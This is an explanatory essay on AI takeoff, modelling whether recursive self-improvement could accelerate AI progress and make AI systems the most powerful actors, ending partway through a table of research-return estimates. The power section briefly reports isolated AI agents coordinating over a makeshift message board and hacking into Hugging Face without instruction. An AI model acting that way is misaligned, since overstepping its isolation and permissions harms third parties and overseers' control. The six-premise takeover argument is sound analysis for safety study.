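# AI takeoff: how recursive self-improvement could make AI systems the most powerful actors

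## What self-improvement, takeoff and power mean here

AI takeoff is the transition from AI systems that can roughly do the work of human experts to systems that far surpass those experts. Many people who expect a takeoff think recursive self-improvement will drive it: AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. For decades this was speculation about machines nobody knew how to build, but part of it is now routine. According to Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, the company's AI model, Claude, was writing more than 80 per cent of the code going into the company's codebase by May 2026. It is still unclear how far this process can go, and whether it could make AI systems more powerful than any person, company or state.

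### How developers build and improve a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. It is a very large network of adjustable numbers. Developers gather text, code and other data and choose a design for the network. They test ideas on small versions and extrapolate the results to full size, because a full-sized attempt costs too much to repeat. Then they start the main training run, in which the network repeatedly predicts the next piece of text while an algorithm adjusts the numbers to reduce its errors. This run can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

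The resulting network can do little more than continue a piece of text, so developers train it further. One method uses problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes many attempts, the program marks them, and further training makes the model more likely to produce text like the successful ones. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits this method with much of the recent improvement in coding and mathematics. Staff then test the model, release it and use it to help develop its successor.

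Each generation improves on the last for three reasons: chips get better, companies buy more of them, and methods improve. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), roughly estimates all three for the past decade. Computing power (compute) became about 1.5 times cheaper each year, and spending on it grew about 2.5-fold a year. Algorithmic efficiency also rose about threefold a year, which means that reaching a given level of capability took about a third as much compute each year. Multiplied together, these give growth of about elevenfold a year, which the report rounds down to ten. Efficiency gains add up quickly. The training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, at predicting text fell about 700-fold by 2026, according to a figure in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

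AI can help with chips too, but new chips need factories that take years to build. A better training method runs on chips a company already owns, and the company can use the improved model for further research almost immediately. Chan and colleagues therefore focus on software, as does most of the debate.

Anthropic splits the work of building AI into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, monitoring training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). Claude can solve loosely described engineering problems on its own, and it can match or beat skilled people at carrying out experiments that someone else has specified. It remains much weaker at choosing goals. Salvaggio describes a test with similar results. Researchers gave AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, the questions behind unpublished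 papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The agents never saw the papers, and the human researchers graded their work. The agents managed the engineering but did not abandon approaches that had plainly failed.

People disagree about how much this weakness matters. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs are years apart and that most progress is incremental and comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Models are already good at that. A sceptic can reply that somebody still has to notice when the whole approach is wrong.

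*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes recursive improvement as something that can happen across a whole research system made up of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers. No program has to rewrite its own code. The system is recursive if the gains from one round make it better able to produce gains in the next. A rising share of AI-written code does not by itself show that this is happening.

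### Good's argument and its hidden step

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing, gave the idea its classic form. An early version appears in his *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would then cost many times more, and a baby Newton only slightly more again. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, far faster than it ever had, and Good guessed that this would happen in 1978.

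Three years later, Good (1965) condensed the argument into a few lines in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". The first such machine would be the last invention that people ever need to make, provided, in the version that Gizmodo prints, that it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Most quotations leave out this condition.

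"Unquestionably" is too strong. Even if a machine can design a better machine, that doesn't mean the improvements will stay large from one generation to the next or come quickly. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers calls the missing step the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

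The thesis could be false because intelligence has an upper limit, because more intelligent systems are not always better designers, or because returns diminish. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, a 10 per cent gain in intelligence leads to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine in that series designs a better one, as Good said, but even if the series continued for ever, intelligence would never rise more than about 21 per cent above its starting point.

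In 1962, Good acknowledged that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but doubted it. He also noted that a selfish machine might not design its own replacement, and proposed letting it enlarge itself instead. Philosophers still disagree about whether self-improvement would lead to an intelligence explosion. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the case for an explosion rests on unsupported assumptions about growth, while *Rebooting the singularity* defends the hypothesis against such criticisms. Economists have since reframed the question as one they can try to measure, which is how strongly an improvement in AI speeds up the next.

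### From self-improvement to explosion

Writers define recursive self-improvement differently. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) uses the term for everything from people doing nearly all the work to AI doing all of it, including cases where the gains soon fizzle out. Anthropic uses it only for an AI system that designs and develops its successor entirely on its own. Recursive self-improvement has begun under Ord's definition but not under Anthropic's, so people who agree on the facts can still appear to disagree. Ord's wider definition is more useful because it leaves the speed of the process and the remaining role of humans as separate questions.

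Full automation of AI research is the point at which AI can do every task in AI research at least as well and as cheaply as human researchers. This definition is about ability, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that companies might still employ people afterwards, because they adopt the technology slowly or because regulation restricts its use.

Self-sustaining acceleration is progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour or compute. Here, as in Chan and colleagues' work, an intelligence explosion is a more dramatic, AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the phrase for the mathematical extreme where capabilities become infinite in a finite time. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gave participants a definition in which the end result is exponential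 growth. That is a low threshold, since the inputs to AI have grown exponentially for a decade without an explosion.

Recursive self-improvement doesn't require full automation. In an imaginary laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, AI at first writes the code and runs the experiments, while people choose which experiments to run. Research goes faster, better models arrive sooner, and those models help a little more than the previous ones did. The leading companies were roughly at this stage in late 2026.

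Suppose AI then learns to choose the experiments as well, and the laboratory no longer needs human staff. Each time algorithmic efficiency doubles, the laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. But suppose each doubling also takes three times as much work as the one before, because the easy ideas have already been found. Each doubling then takes 50% longer than the last, so progress slows even though the research is fully automated.

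Suppose ideas are slightly easier to find, so that each doubling of efficiency takes 1.96 times as much work as the last. Each doubling then takes 98 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, ten take about nine years, and by the end efficiency is growing only about a fifth faster than at the start. This acceleration is self-sustaining, but too slow to be called an explosion. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as much work as the last, and the first again takes a year, each takes a quarter less time than the one before and the tenth takes less than a month. This is close to an illustrative calculation by Chan and colleagues, in which each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. The calculation assumes full automation and ignores any shortage of compute or data.

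These stages don't have to arrive in order. Self-sustaining acceleration requires that the human workforce not grow, but people can still do some of the work, so it could in principle start before full automation. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculated that the present loop was too weak to sustain acceleration by itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

### Yardsticks of takeoff speed

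Takeoff speed is how long the takeoff lasts. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured it as the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The research group AI Impacts summarises his categories as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries).

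Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed an economic test for slow takeoff in 2018. According to AI Impacts, he calls takeoff slow if there is a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Even a slow takeoff by this test would involve growth averaging about 19 per cent a year over four years, roughly six times the recent pace of the world economy.

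In a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson measured takeoff as the time between two levels of automation. The first is when AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and the second is when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that automating the task would be profitable and that an organisation could make the necessary changes within a year if it gave them priority. Davidson's best guess was that this period would last three years, and he expected the further step to superintelligence to take less than one year.

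The three measures can give different results for the same events. The period Davidson measures ends at about the point where Bostrom's begins, so a takeoff that is slow by one measure may be fast by the other. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy also acknowledges a weakness in the economic test, which is that AI capabilities could grow explosively while bottlenecks and delays elsewhere keep economic output almost unchanged. Anyone watching only economic statistics might then learn about the takeoff late.

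A "slow" takeoff is not necessarily gradual, and even a gradual one can be fast. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI is a perfect substitute for human workers and its output triples every year. Four years before AI matches total human output, it produces only about 1 per cent as much. Over those four years the combined output of people and AI roughly doubles, and any growth in human output takes it past double. In the following year AI output rises to three times human output, and the total doubles again. This is a slow takeoff by Christiano's test. Growth is smooth throughout, yet AI goes from about 1 per cent of the economy to three-quarters of it in five years.

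Even without sudden jumps, AI capabilities could rise too fast for anyone to react. The model in Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy assumes that capabilities rise continuously with research effort, yet Davidson put the chance of a takeoff shorter than about ten months at one in five.

How long a takeoff lasts is also a separate question from when it begins. One could begin in 2027 and take fifteen years, or begin in 2050 and take fifteen weeks. Good's guess of 1978 was wrong, but that isn't evidence about how fast a takeoff would go once it started. In practice, though, the two questions are linked. In Davidson's Open Philanthropy model, the easier human-level AI is to build, the sooner it tends to arrive and the shorter the takeoff tends to be.

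### Power, and the argument in six premises

Power is the ability to get one's way against others who resist. It differs from capability, since a chess program can beat every human player without having power over any of them. Genewein and colleagues imagine a superintelligence more capable than large organisations of humans, but add that it would not be omnipotent.

An actor pursues its own aims and can get its way against others, while a tool serves someone else's aims. A machine doesn't need feelings to be an actor. Good answered the objection that machines cannot have motives by saying that homing missiles behave as if they did. The missile is still a tool, because whoever fired it chose the target. AI agents are harder to classify. In July 2026 OpenAI set roughly 1,200 of them to work on cybersecurity tests, each supposedly cut off from the others. They coordinated over a makeshift message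 board and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Chan and colleagues recount. Nobody had told them to do this, but acting outside instructions for a while is far from having lasting power.

Institutions, as well as people and AI systems, can hold power, and today institutions hold most of it. They are organised bodies, such as states, companies, courts and markets, whose rules, resources and authority outlast their members.

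With these terms in place, the case that recursive self-improvement could make AI systems the most powerful actors comes down to six premises.

1. AI can do the research. It must do enough of the work, cheaply enough, to become the main source of progress. The doubt at present is about judgement: which problems to choose and when to give up on an idea.
2. The returns to research effort are high enough. Better AI has to speed research up by more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down. In agriculture, computer hardware and drug development, Chan and colleagues note, steady progress has required ever more researchers.
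3. No bottleneck stops the loop. A bottleneck is an input or task that limits the whole process however fast the rest becomes. Candidates include compute for experiments, data, training runs that take months, and any task that only people can do.
4. The gains reach abilities that matter in the world. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI might improve rapidly at the narrow skills of AI research without improving as much at economically valuable work. Chalmers had already seen that an ability which does not feed on itself will explode only if it rises along with one that does. Scientific ability, he thought, was a likelier candidate for this than happiness.
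5. A lead in those abilities yields power. Existing checks on power work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others, Chan and colleagues argue, and Ord expects a wider gap between the leader and its rivals to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Bostrom's name for the extreme case, a lead large enough for complete world domination, is a decisive strategic advantage.
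6. The AI systems, and not those who direct them, hold that power. Good hoped for the opposite. He wanted there to be, sooner or later, only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations.

Someone who accepts the first five premises but rejects the sixth should still expect power to become drastically concentrated in the hands of a company, a government or a small group of people. Someone who rejects the fourth could accept an explosion in AI research and still expect the rest of the world to change at an ordinary pace.

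An argument with six premises is also weaker than it seems when each premise sounds likely. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, all six would be true only about a quarter of the time. The real figure could be much higher because the premises are not independent. For example, AI that was very good at research would probably also be good at finding ways round a shortage of data or compute. Even if a premise is false, AI systems might still become the most powerful actors slowly, without an explosion, as people hand over one decision after another.

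## When the improvement loop speeds up and when it fades

The loop speeds up if better AI adds research effort faster than new ideas get harder to find, and fades if it adds effort more slowly. In 1995, the economist Charles Jones published an equation that includes both effects to explain how technology grows across a whole economy. Several recent models of recursive self-improvement start from it.

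### Jones's equation and the meaning of r

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, which in the AI version means algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is how productive each researcher is. The argument depends on the two exponents.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. Economists usually assume a lower value, because people working at the same time repeat each other's experiments and spend time coordinating. With λ at 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds progress up by only 52 per cent.

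The exponent β (beta) captures ideas getting harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ L^λ A^(−β)

If β is above zero and the staff stays the same size, the growth rate falls as A rises. With β at 0.4, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 24 per cent. Technology keeps improving for ever under this equation, but by a smaller percentage each year.

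Steady growth therefore needs a growing workforce. In Ord's summary, Jones explained that better technology had let the population grow exponentially, which drove the exponential growth of technology. For the growth rate to stay constant, L^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β, so A doubles λ/β times for every doubling of L. This ratio is the returns to research effort, r.

### What changes when AI supplies the labour

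Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computing power, C, so that the number of AI researchers rises in step with efficiency. Research labour is then C × A, and putting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

growth rate of A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

Since C is fixed, progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, because the growth rate then rises as A rises. Progress slows if β is larger, and efficiency grows at a constant percentage rate if the two are equal. Progress therefore accelerates when the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. Each doubling of efficiency doubles labour, which is enough for r further doublings of efficiency.

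Ord instead uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. The two versions cross 1 at the same point but otherwise differ. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, r is 1.5 here and 1.2 in Ord's notation, so values of r from different papers are not always comparable.

The step L = C × A also assumes that measured gains in efficiency apply to running AI models. Most measurements concern the compute needed to train a model, while the number of AI researchers depends on the compute needed to run one. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, treats both kinds of efficiency as doubling roughly every six months, with considerable uncertainty. The derivation also assumes that research needs only labour, so it leaves out the possibility that a shortage of chips for experiments could slow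 progress.

### Two worked cases

This example starts from that six-month doubling time, with λ at 0.6. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 1.52. If β is 0.4, the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas multiplies it by 0.76, for a net factor of 1.15, so each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before. If β is 0.75, that difficulty multiplies the growth rate by 0.59, which more than cancels the gain from the larger workforce, and each doubling takes about 1.11 times as long.

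| | β = 0.4 (r = 1.5) | β = 0.6 (r = 1) | β = 0.75 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2nd doubling | 5.2 months | 6 months | 6.7 months |
| 10th doubling | 1.7 months | 6 months | 15 months |
| 20th doubling | 13 days | 6 months | 43 months |
| First ten together | 35 months | 60 months | 100 months |
| First twenty together | 43 months | 120 months | 383 months |

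The accelerating and fading cases look much alike for the first few doublings. But the accelerating case reaches the twentieth doubling, a millionfold gain, 28 years before the fading one. Its remaining doublings, infinitely many, all fit into the next three months, so the whole series takes about 46 months.

Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on r, but its pace depends on the gap between λ and β. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses illustrative values of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, taken from Chan and colleagues. These give an r of about 1.39, lower than the 1.5 in the table. Yet if the first doubling still takes six months, all the doublings would fit into about 25 months instead of 46, because the gap is 0.39 instead of 0.2.

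A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output, whereas duplicated effort would make it less than double. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff argued for something similar in an afterthought to a 1985 paper. He pointed out that human scientists can share only what they can put into words, while the parts of one large machine could have full access to each other.

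The wait is very long when λ is only slightly larger than β. If the gap is 0.02, the doublings take 36 years to complete, and halving the gap doubles the wait. Li and colleagues prove that if someone knows λ is larger than β but can't rule out a gap arbitrarily close to zero, an explosion is certain in the model but the average waiting time is infinite. When they let ideas arrive at random moments, the threshold stays the same, but the explosion has a range of possible dates. Even if an observer knows every parameter, their uncertainty about the time remaining never shrinks as a proportion of that time.

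### A fading loop can still be fast

Automation also changes the starting speed, which r doesn't describe. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches experts at research, at running costs like today's, a single leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. With λ at 0.6, a thousandfold increase in labour would make progress about 63 times faster if nothing else held it back. Forethought's rough guess is a much smaller speed-up, with the doubling time falling from six months to one or two.

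Even a fading loop can produce large gains. In Forethought's example, r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Each doubling then takes 35 per cent longer than the last, so the loop is fading. Efficiency still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year, which Forethought compares with the current yearly gain from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. The literature calls this a fizzle, which can give the wrong impression. For the first year or so, the size of the initial jump may matter more than whether r is above or below 1.

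The exponents can also change over time. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of the process than others, which would produce growth spurts. Suppose that training a model involves two necessary processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress may accelerate for a while, but even if that process no longer needed any compute, the total would fall only by half. Other improvements have low limits. Code that already runs at half of a chip's potential speed can at most become twice as fast. So even if r is above 1 today, it may not be after the next few doublings.

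### Faster than exponential without reaching infinity

In the accelerating case, the equation gives infinitely many doublings before a fixed date. On a graph, the curve climbs towards a vertical line that it never crosses, called a vertical asymptote or a singularity. Li and colleagues recount that in 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted such a curve to two thousand years of world population, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth slowed long before that date.

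Ord doubts that anyone modelling AI expects a real infinity. Researchers take an infinity in a model as a sign that the model stops being valid sometime before the date when the infinity would occur. But the asymptote still affects how people imagine an explosion, and Ord's August 2026 paper shows that the asymptote is much harder to reach than Jones's equation suggests.

Part of the problem is the form of the equation. If the growth of A depends on a power of A, every curve that is faster than exponential has an asymptote. Ord considers a general rule instead, dA/dt = f(A), and works out how long A takes to climb to infinity. A small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the total time is the sum of these over all levels of A. If the sum is finite, there is an asymptote. It can also be infinite when growth is faster than exponential, as with this rule:

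dA/dt = A log A

The growth rate here is log A, which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential curve. But A remains finite at every date, because the time needed to reach a level A increases with log(log A), which also rises without limit, though very slowly. If A goes from 10 to 100 in some period, it reaches 10,000 after another period of the same length and 100 million after a third.

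Ord suggests how this rule could arise. Suppose there are A AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of A because they learn a little from one another. Their total contribution is then proportional to A log A. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this form for much the same reason, and because it doesn't lead to infinite growth in finite time. But a little duplicated effort or a few harder ideas would be enough to break the rule. Ord would have considered this possibility little more than a footnote if the equation didn't have a second problem.

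### Generation time

Jones's equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each tiny gain immediately helped to produce the next. Real feedback takes time. Ord's example is a microphone 30 metres from a loudspeaker. The volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because that is how long the sound takes to get back to the microphone. In AI, a step can last months, because people or AI systems must design, train and test a new model before it can help develop the next one.

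Whether improvement happens in discrete steps or continuously makes a large difference to the mathematics. Suppose A starts at 2 and each pass round the loop adds A². The sequence is 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million. If every pass takes the same time, A grows extremely fast but is still finite at any date, because only finitely many passes have happened by then. Under the continuous version of the same rule, dA/dt = A², A reaches infinity in half the time of one pass.

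Ord calls the length of one pass the generation time, and proves that A has a vertical asymptote if, and only if, two conditions both hold:

1. The generation times must shrink so quickly that infinitely many passes fit into a finite period. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps.
2. The gains from all the passes must add up to infinity, although each one can be small.

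The proof has three cases. If only finitely many passes happen before a given date, and each adds a finite amount, A is finite on that date. If infinitely many passes happen before that date but their gains have a finite sum, A stays below a limit. If infinitely many passes happen before that date and their gains have an infinite sum, A passes every level before it.

Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, meet the Zeno condition because they add up to two years. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, don't meet it because their total grows without limit, though slowly. The first thousand generations would take about seven and a half years, and the first million about fourteen.

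Doing extremely well on one condition can't make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, each pass multiplies A by 2^A, but the generation time shrinks only as 1/n, where n counts the passes, so there is no asymptote. In another, the nth pass adds just 1/n to A, but there is an asymptote because the generation time shrinks slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01.

Doubling time is not a substitute for generation time. If every pass takes six months but each brings a much larger improvement than the last, the doubling time falls towards zero while the generation time stays at six months. Growth is then faster than exponential, but it can't reach infinity in a finite time.

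### Solomonoff's chips

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) noted that the cost of computing halved about every four years, and assumed that the rate of improvement was proportional to the number of computer scientists, human and artificial. Once there were as many artificial scientists as human ones, the cost would halve every two years. Cheaper computing would then buy more artificial scientists, who would make it cheaper still. If spending continued at ten million dollars a year, the equations reached infinity after about eleven years.

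Solomonoff didn't believe the infinite result. He warned that such results usually indicate that the equations have stopped being valid, and predicted instead that the artificial scientific community would grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years. His equations also favored fast growth because they left out β, so new ideas in chip design never got harder to find.

Ord retells the example in a simpler form. Digital researchers work on faster chips, and when the chips double in speed, so do the researchers. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one and the third takes half a year, so speed reaches infinity after four years. Generation time shrinks exponentially, so the Zeno condition holds. The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that exponential improvement isn't necessary. It is enough for each generation's speed to rise with the square of its number, but a rise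 only in proportion to the number is too slow.

Factories need time to make each new generation of chips, though, so the doubling time can't keep shrinking forever. Suppose the minimum is six months. The doublings then take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 6 months and so on. After four years, when chip speed would have become infinite without this minimum, chips are 16 times as fast as at the start.

### What a minimum generation time leaves standing

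The same reasoning applies to any improvement loop. If every pass takes at least some fixed time, only finitely many passes can happen before any given date, so an asymptote is impossible whatever the value of r. Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. An AI system can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but Ord expects such short loops to run out of improvements quickly unless the model itself changes. Loops that change the model include a training run, which currently takes months.

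So growth can't become infinite in finite time, but it can still be very fast. If each pass in the table's accelerating case brings one doubling and takes at least a month, the doublings speed up as before for the first 39 months, until they reach that minimum. From then on, efficiency doubles every month, or grows about 4,000-fold a year. By month 46, when the original equation reaches infinity, efficiency in this version has grown a millionfold. Software improves so much faster than the chips because its passes start at six months instead of two years, and can fall to one month instead of six.

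Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through roughly four phases. Growth starts out exponential, at the speed of human research. It becomes faster than exponential as AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth is exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, efficiency or intelligence levels off as it approaches some ceiling. This sequence assumes that each pass improves AI by a constant proportion. Growth would become linear if each pass added only a constant amount, and could stay faster than exponential if the passes brought larger and larger proportional gains.

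Li and colleagues study the last possibility by adding a fixed delay to the loop. They too find that any delay prevents growth from reaching infinity in finite time. But if r is above 1, the practical outlook is hardly more reassuring, because the number of completed doublings eventually multiplies by r during each delay. With r at 1.5 and a six-month delay, 20 doublings become 30 after six months and 45 after a year.

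The main worries about an intelligence explosion do not depend on growth becoming infinite. Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half if r stays at the levels researchers have estimated from past progress and no other bottleneck appears. Ord adds that even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

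A minimum time per pass can still weaken these finite forecasts. In the example with one-month passes, progress never exceeds six times its starting speed. To reach ten times, each monthly pass would have to improve efficiency about threefold instead of twofold. Anyone predicting a tenfold speed-up should therefore be able to say how long each pass takes and how much it improves efficiency.

The speed of progress isn't enough to show what kind of growth is happening. Ord points out that if an intelligence measure grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, and this pattern continued, growth would be faster than exponential but would have no asymptote, though many people would probably expect one. Whether there is an asymptote depends on the whole future course of growth, so a few months of data can't show it. Ord suggests that regulators could require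 leading companies to report their generation times.

### The threshold as a reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, arrives at the same threshold by a route that resembles the study of epidemics. An epidemic grows if each infected person infects more than one other. Burtsev's reproduction number shows whether an improvement in AI leads to more than enough further improvement to replace itself:

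R_AI = χa/σ

Here a is how much an improvement in AI could raise later research productivity, χ (chi) is the share of that gain that remains after reviewing, testing and training, and σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder. Improvements grow from one cycle to the next when R_AI is above 1 and fade when it is below 1. Jones's equation with AI labour is a special case where χa = λ, σ = β and R_AI = r.

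This version is useful because χ depends on the organisation as well as the model. Suppose a is 3 and σ is 2. A company that turns half of the potential gain into better successors has a reproduction number of 0.75. If better testing and review raise that share to four-fifths, the number rises to 1.2 without any change in the AI. In Burtsev's basic model, hiring more people or buying more chips makes progress faster but leaves the number unchanged, so rapid progress alone doesn't show that improvements are self-reinforcing. Companies that are each below the threshold alone can be above it together if they learn enough from one another.

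In Burtsev's model, an improvement's effect can also grow by at most a factor of R_AI, the reproduction number, during each pass round the loop, however much money and labour a company adds. To go faster, the company has to shorten each pass or raise R_AI.

### Efficiency is not intelligence

In all the worked examples, A measures how efficiently AI researchers run. When A doubles, a company can run twice as many researchers of the same quality. Ord therefore calls this an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and notes that nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion in intelligence itself. Ord treats the efficiency explosion as a rough lower bound, since AI that can do research could also work on making its successors more intelligent whenever that was more useful.

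Intelligence is hard to measure, and whether its growth looks exponential can depend on the scale. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for players. But Elo is a logarithmic measure of the odds of beating a fixed opponent, and those odds have grown exponentially. Neither scale is obviously the right one. Switching to a logarithmic scale can't remove a vertical asymptote, though, because the logarithm of a quantity that rises without limit also rises without limit.

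Other changes of scale can remove an infinite value. If an AI system makes mistakes less and less often, the average time between mistakes may go to infinity, but this only means that its error rate on that kind of task has fallen to zero. Ord sees a similar problem with the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with 50% success, measured by how long a skilled person would need. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability at routine computer work, but the model might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

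More AI researchers may also be a poor substitute for better ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) objects that Jones's equation allows enough weak researchers to match any strong one. The equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and Tadepalli finds this implausible. The paper separates efficiency, the research output per unit of compute on tasks that AI can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

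In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough, and each has its own version of r. If only efficiency improves, AI researchers become plentiful but have to wait for people to do the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, the same limited AI workforce has to cover more tasks. Progress therefore depends on the lower of the two r values.

In Tadepalli's model, AI never takes over every task, but an explosion can still happen if the share left to people shrinks fast enough. With the value Tadepalli uses for how easily one research task can substitute for another, halving the human share raises the maximum research output about sixfold. Efficiency then has to improve enough to supply the AI labour needed to reach this maximum.

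## How strong the loop is estimated to be

Nobody can yet measure r for AI researchers, because no company has handed all of its research over to AI. Economists estimate it from human research by dividing the number of times efficiency doubled over a period by the number of times research effort doubled. If efficiency triples every year while effort doubles every year, r is about 1.6. This calculation is exact only when both grow at steady rates, and the result applies to AI only if AI labour advances research in the same way as human labour did.

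### Estimates from human research

Ideas get harder to find, which means that β in Jones's equation is above zero. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues documented this trend in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), which Cunningham and colleagues cite as evidence for industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

Sceptics of an intelligence explosion often point out that ideas get harder to find, but that doesn't mean r is below 1. According to an earlier estimate that Forethought reports, the cost of computing power halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, and about five times for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. Forethought suspects that these figures are somewhat too high. Even so, r for hardware has been far above 1 while ideas were getting harder to find. Hardware progress didn't explode, because people did the research and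 better chips did little to produce more engineers.

Much of the evidence on software comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated r for chess engines, measuring progress by the engines' ratings. Epoch AI has also estimated r for image recognition, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and two older kinds of problem-solving software. For image recognition, it used the number of researchers in the field as a proxy for research effort.

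Forethought's March 2025 report put the most weight on image recognition, as the closest match to modern AI. It also made a much cruder estimate for algorithms of every kind. The median algorithm became about 28 per cent more efficient each year on large problems. American programming jobs and computer science degrees, a rough proxy for research effort, grew about 7 per cent a year between 1970 and 2014. Together, these rates give an r of about 4, which Forethought advises treating with particular caution.

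Forethought then adjusted the software estimates, most of which count only reductions in the computing power needed to train a model. They leave out gains from fine-tuning, from faster ways of running the model and from new abilities. Forethought judged that these omissions could justify doubling r, and perhaps doubling it again, and settled on a best guess of 1 to 4. It then lowered this to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of chips and the scenario assumes a fixed one. These adjustments are judgement calls, and they affect the estimate more than the differences between most of the measured values do.

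Ho and Whitfill published new estimates for Epoch AI later in 2025. They covered image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models, and measured research effort by the number of published papers. The three central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9, and the one for language models was the highest.

Ho and Whitfill also tried a different method for language models, using OpenAI's resources from 2022 to 2025. The company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They guessed that compute took up two-thirds of the research budget, which means research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Efficiency rose about threefold a year, so r comes to roughly 0.96, just below the threshold of 1. Their estimate for language models based on counting papers was well above it.

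Tadepalli made a further estimate in October 2026, based mainly on the falling cost of running models, which determines how many AI researchers a company can afford. The most direct evidence was the amount of compute open models need to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. Combining this with three estimates of training efficiency gave an improvement of about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year, which gives an estimated r of 1.07.

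| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engines | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Language models, from OpenAI's inputs | 0.96 | | calculated from Ho and Whitfill |
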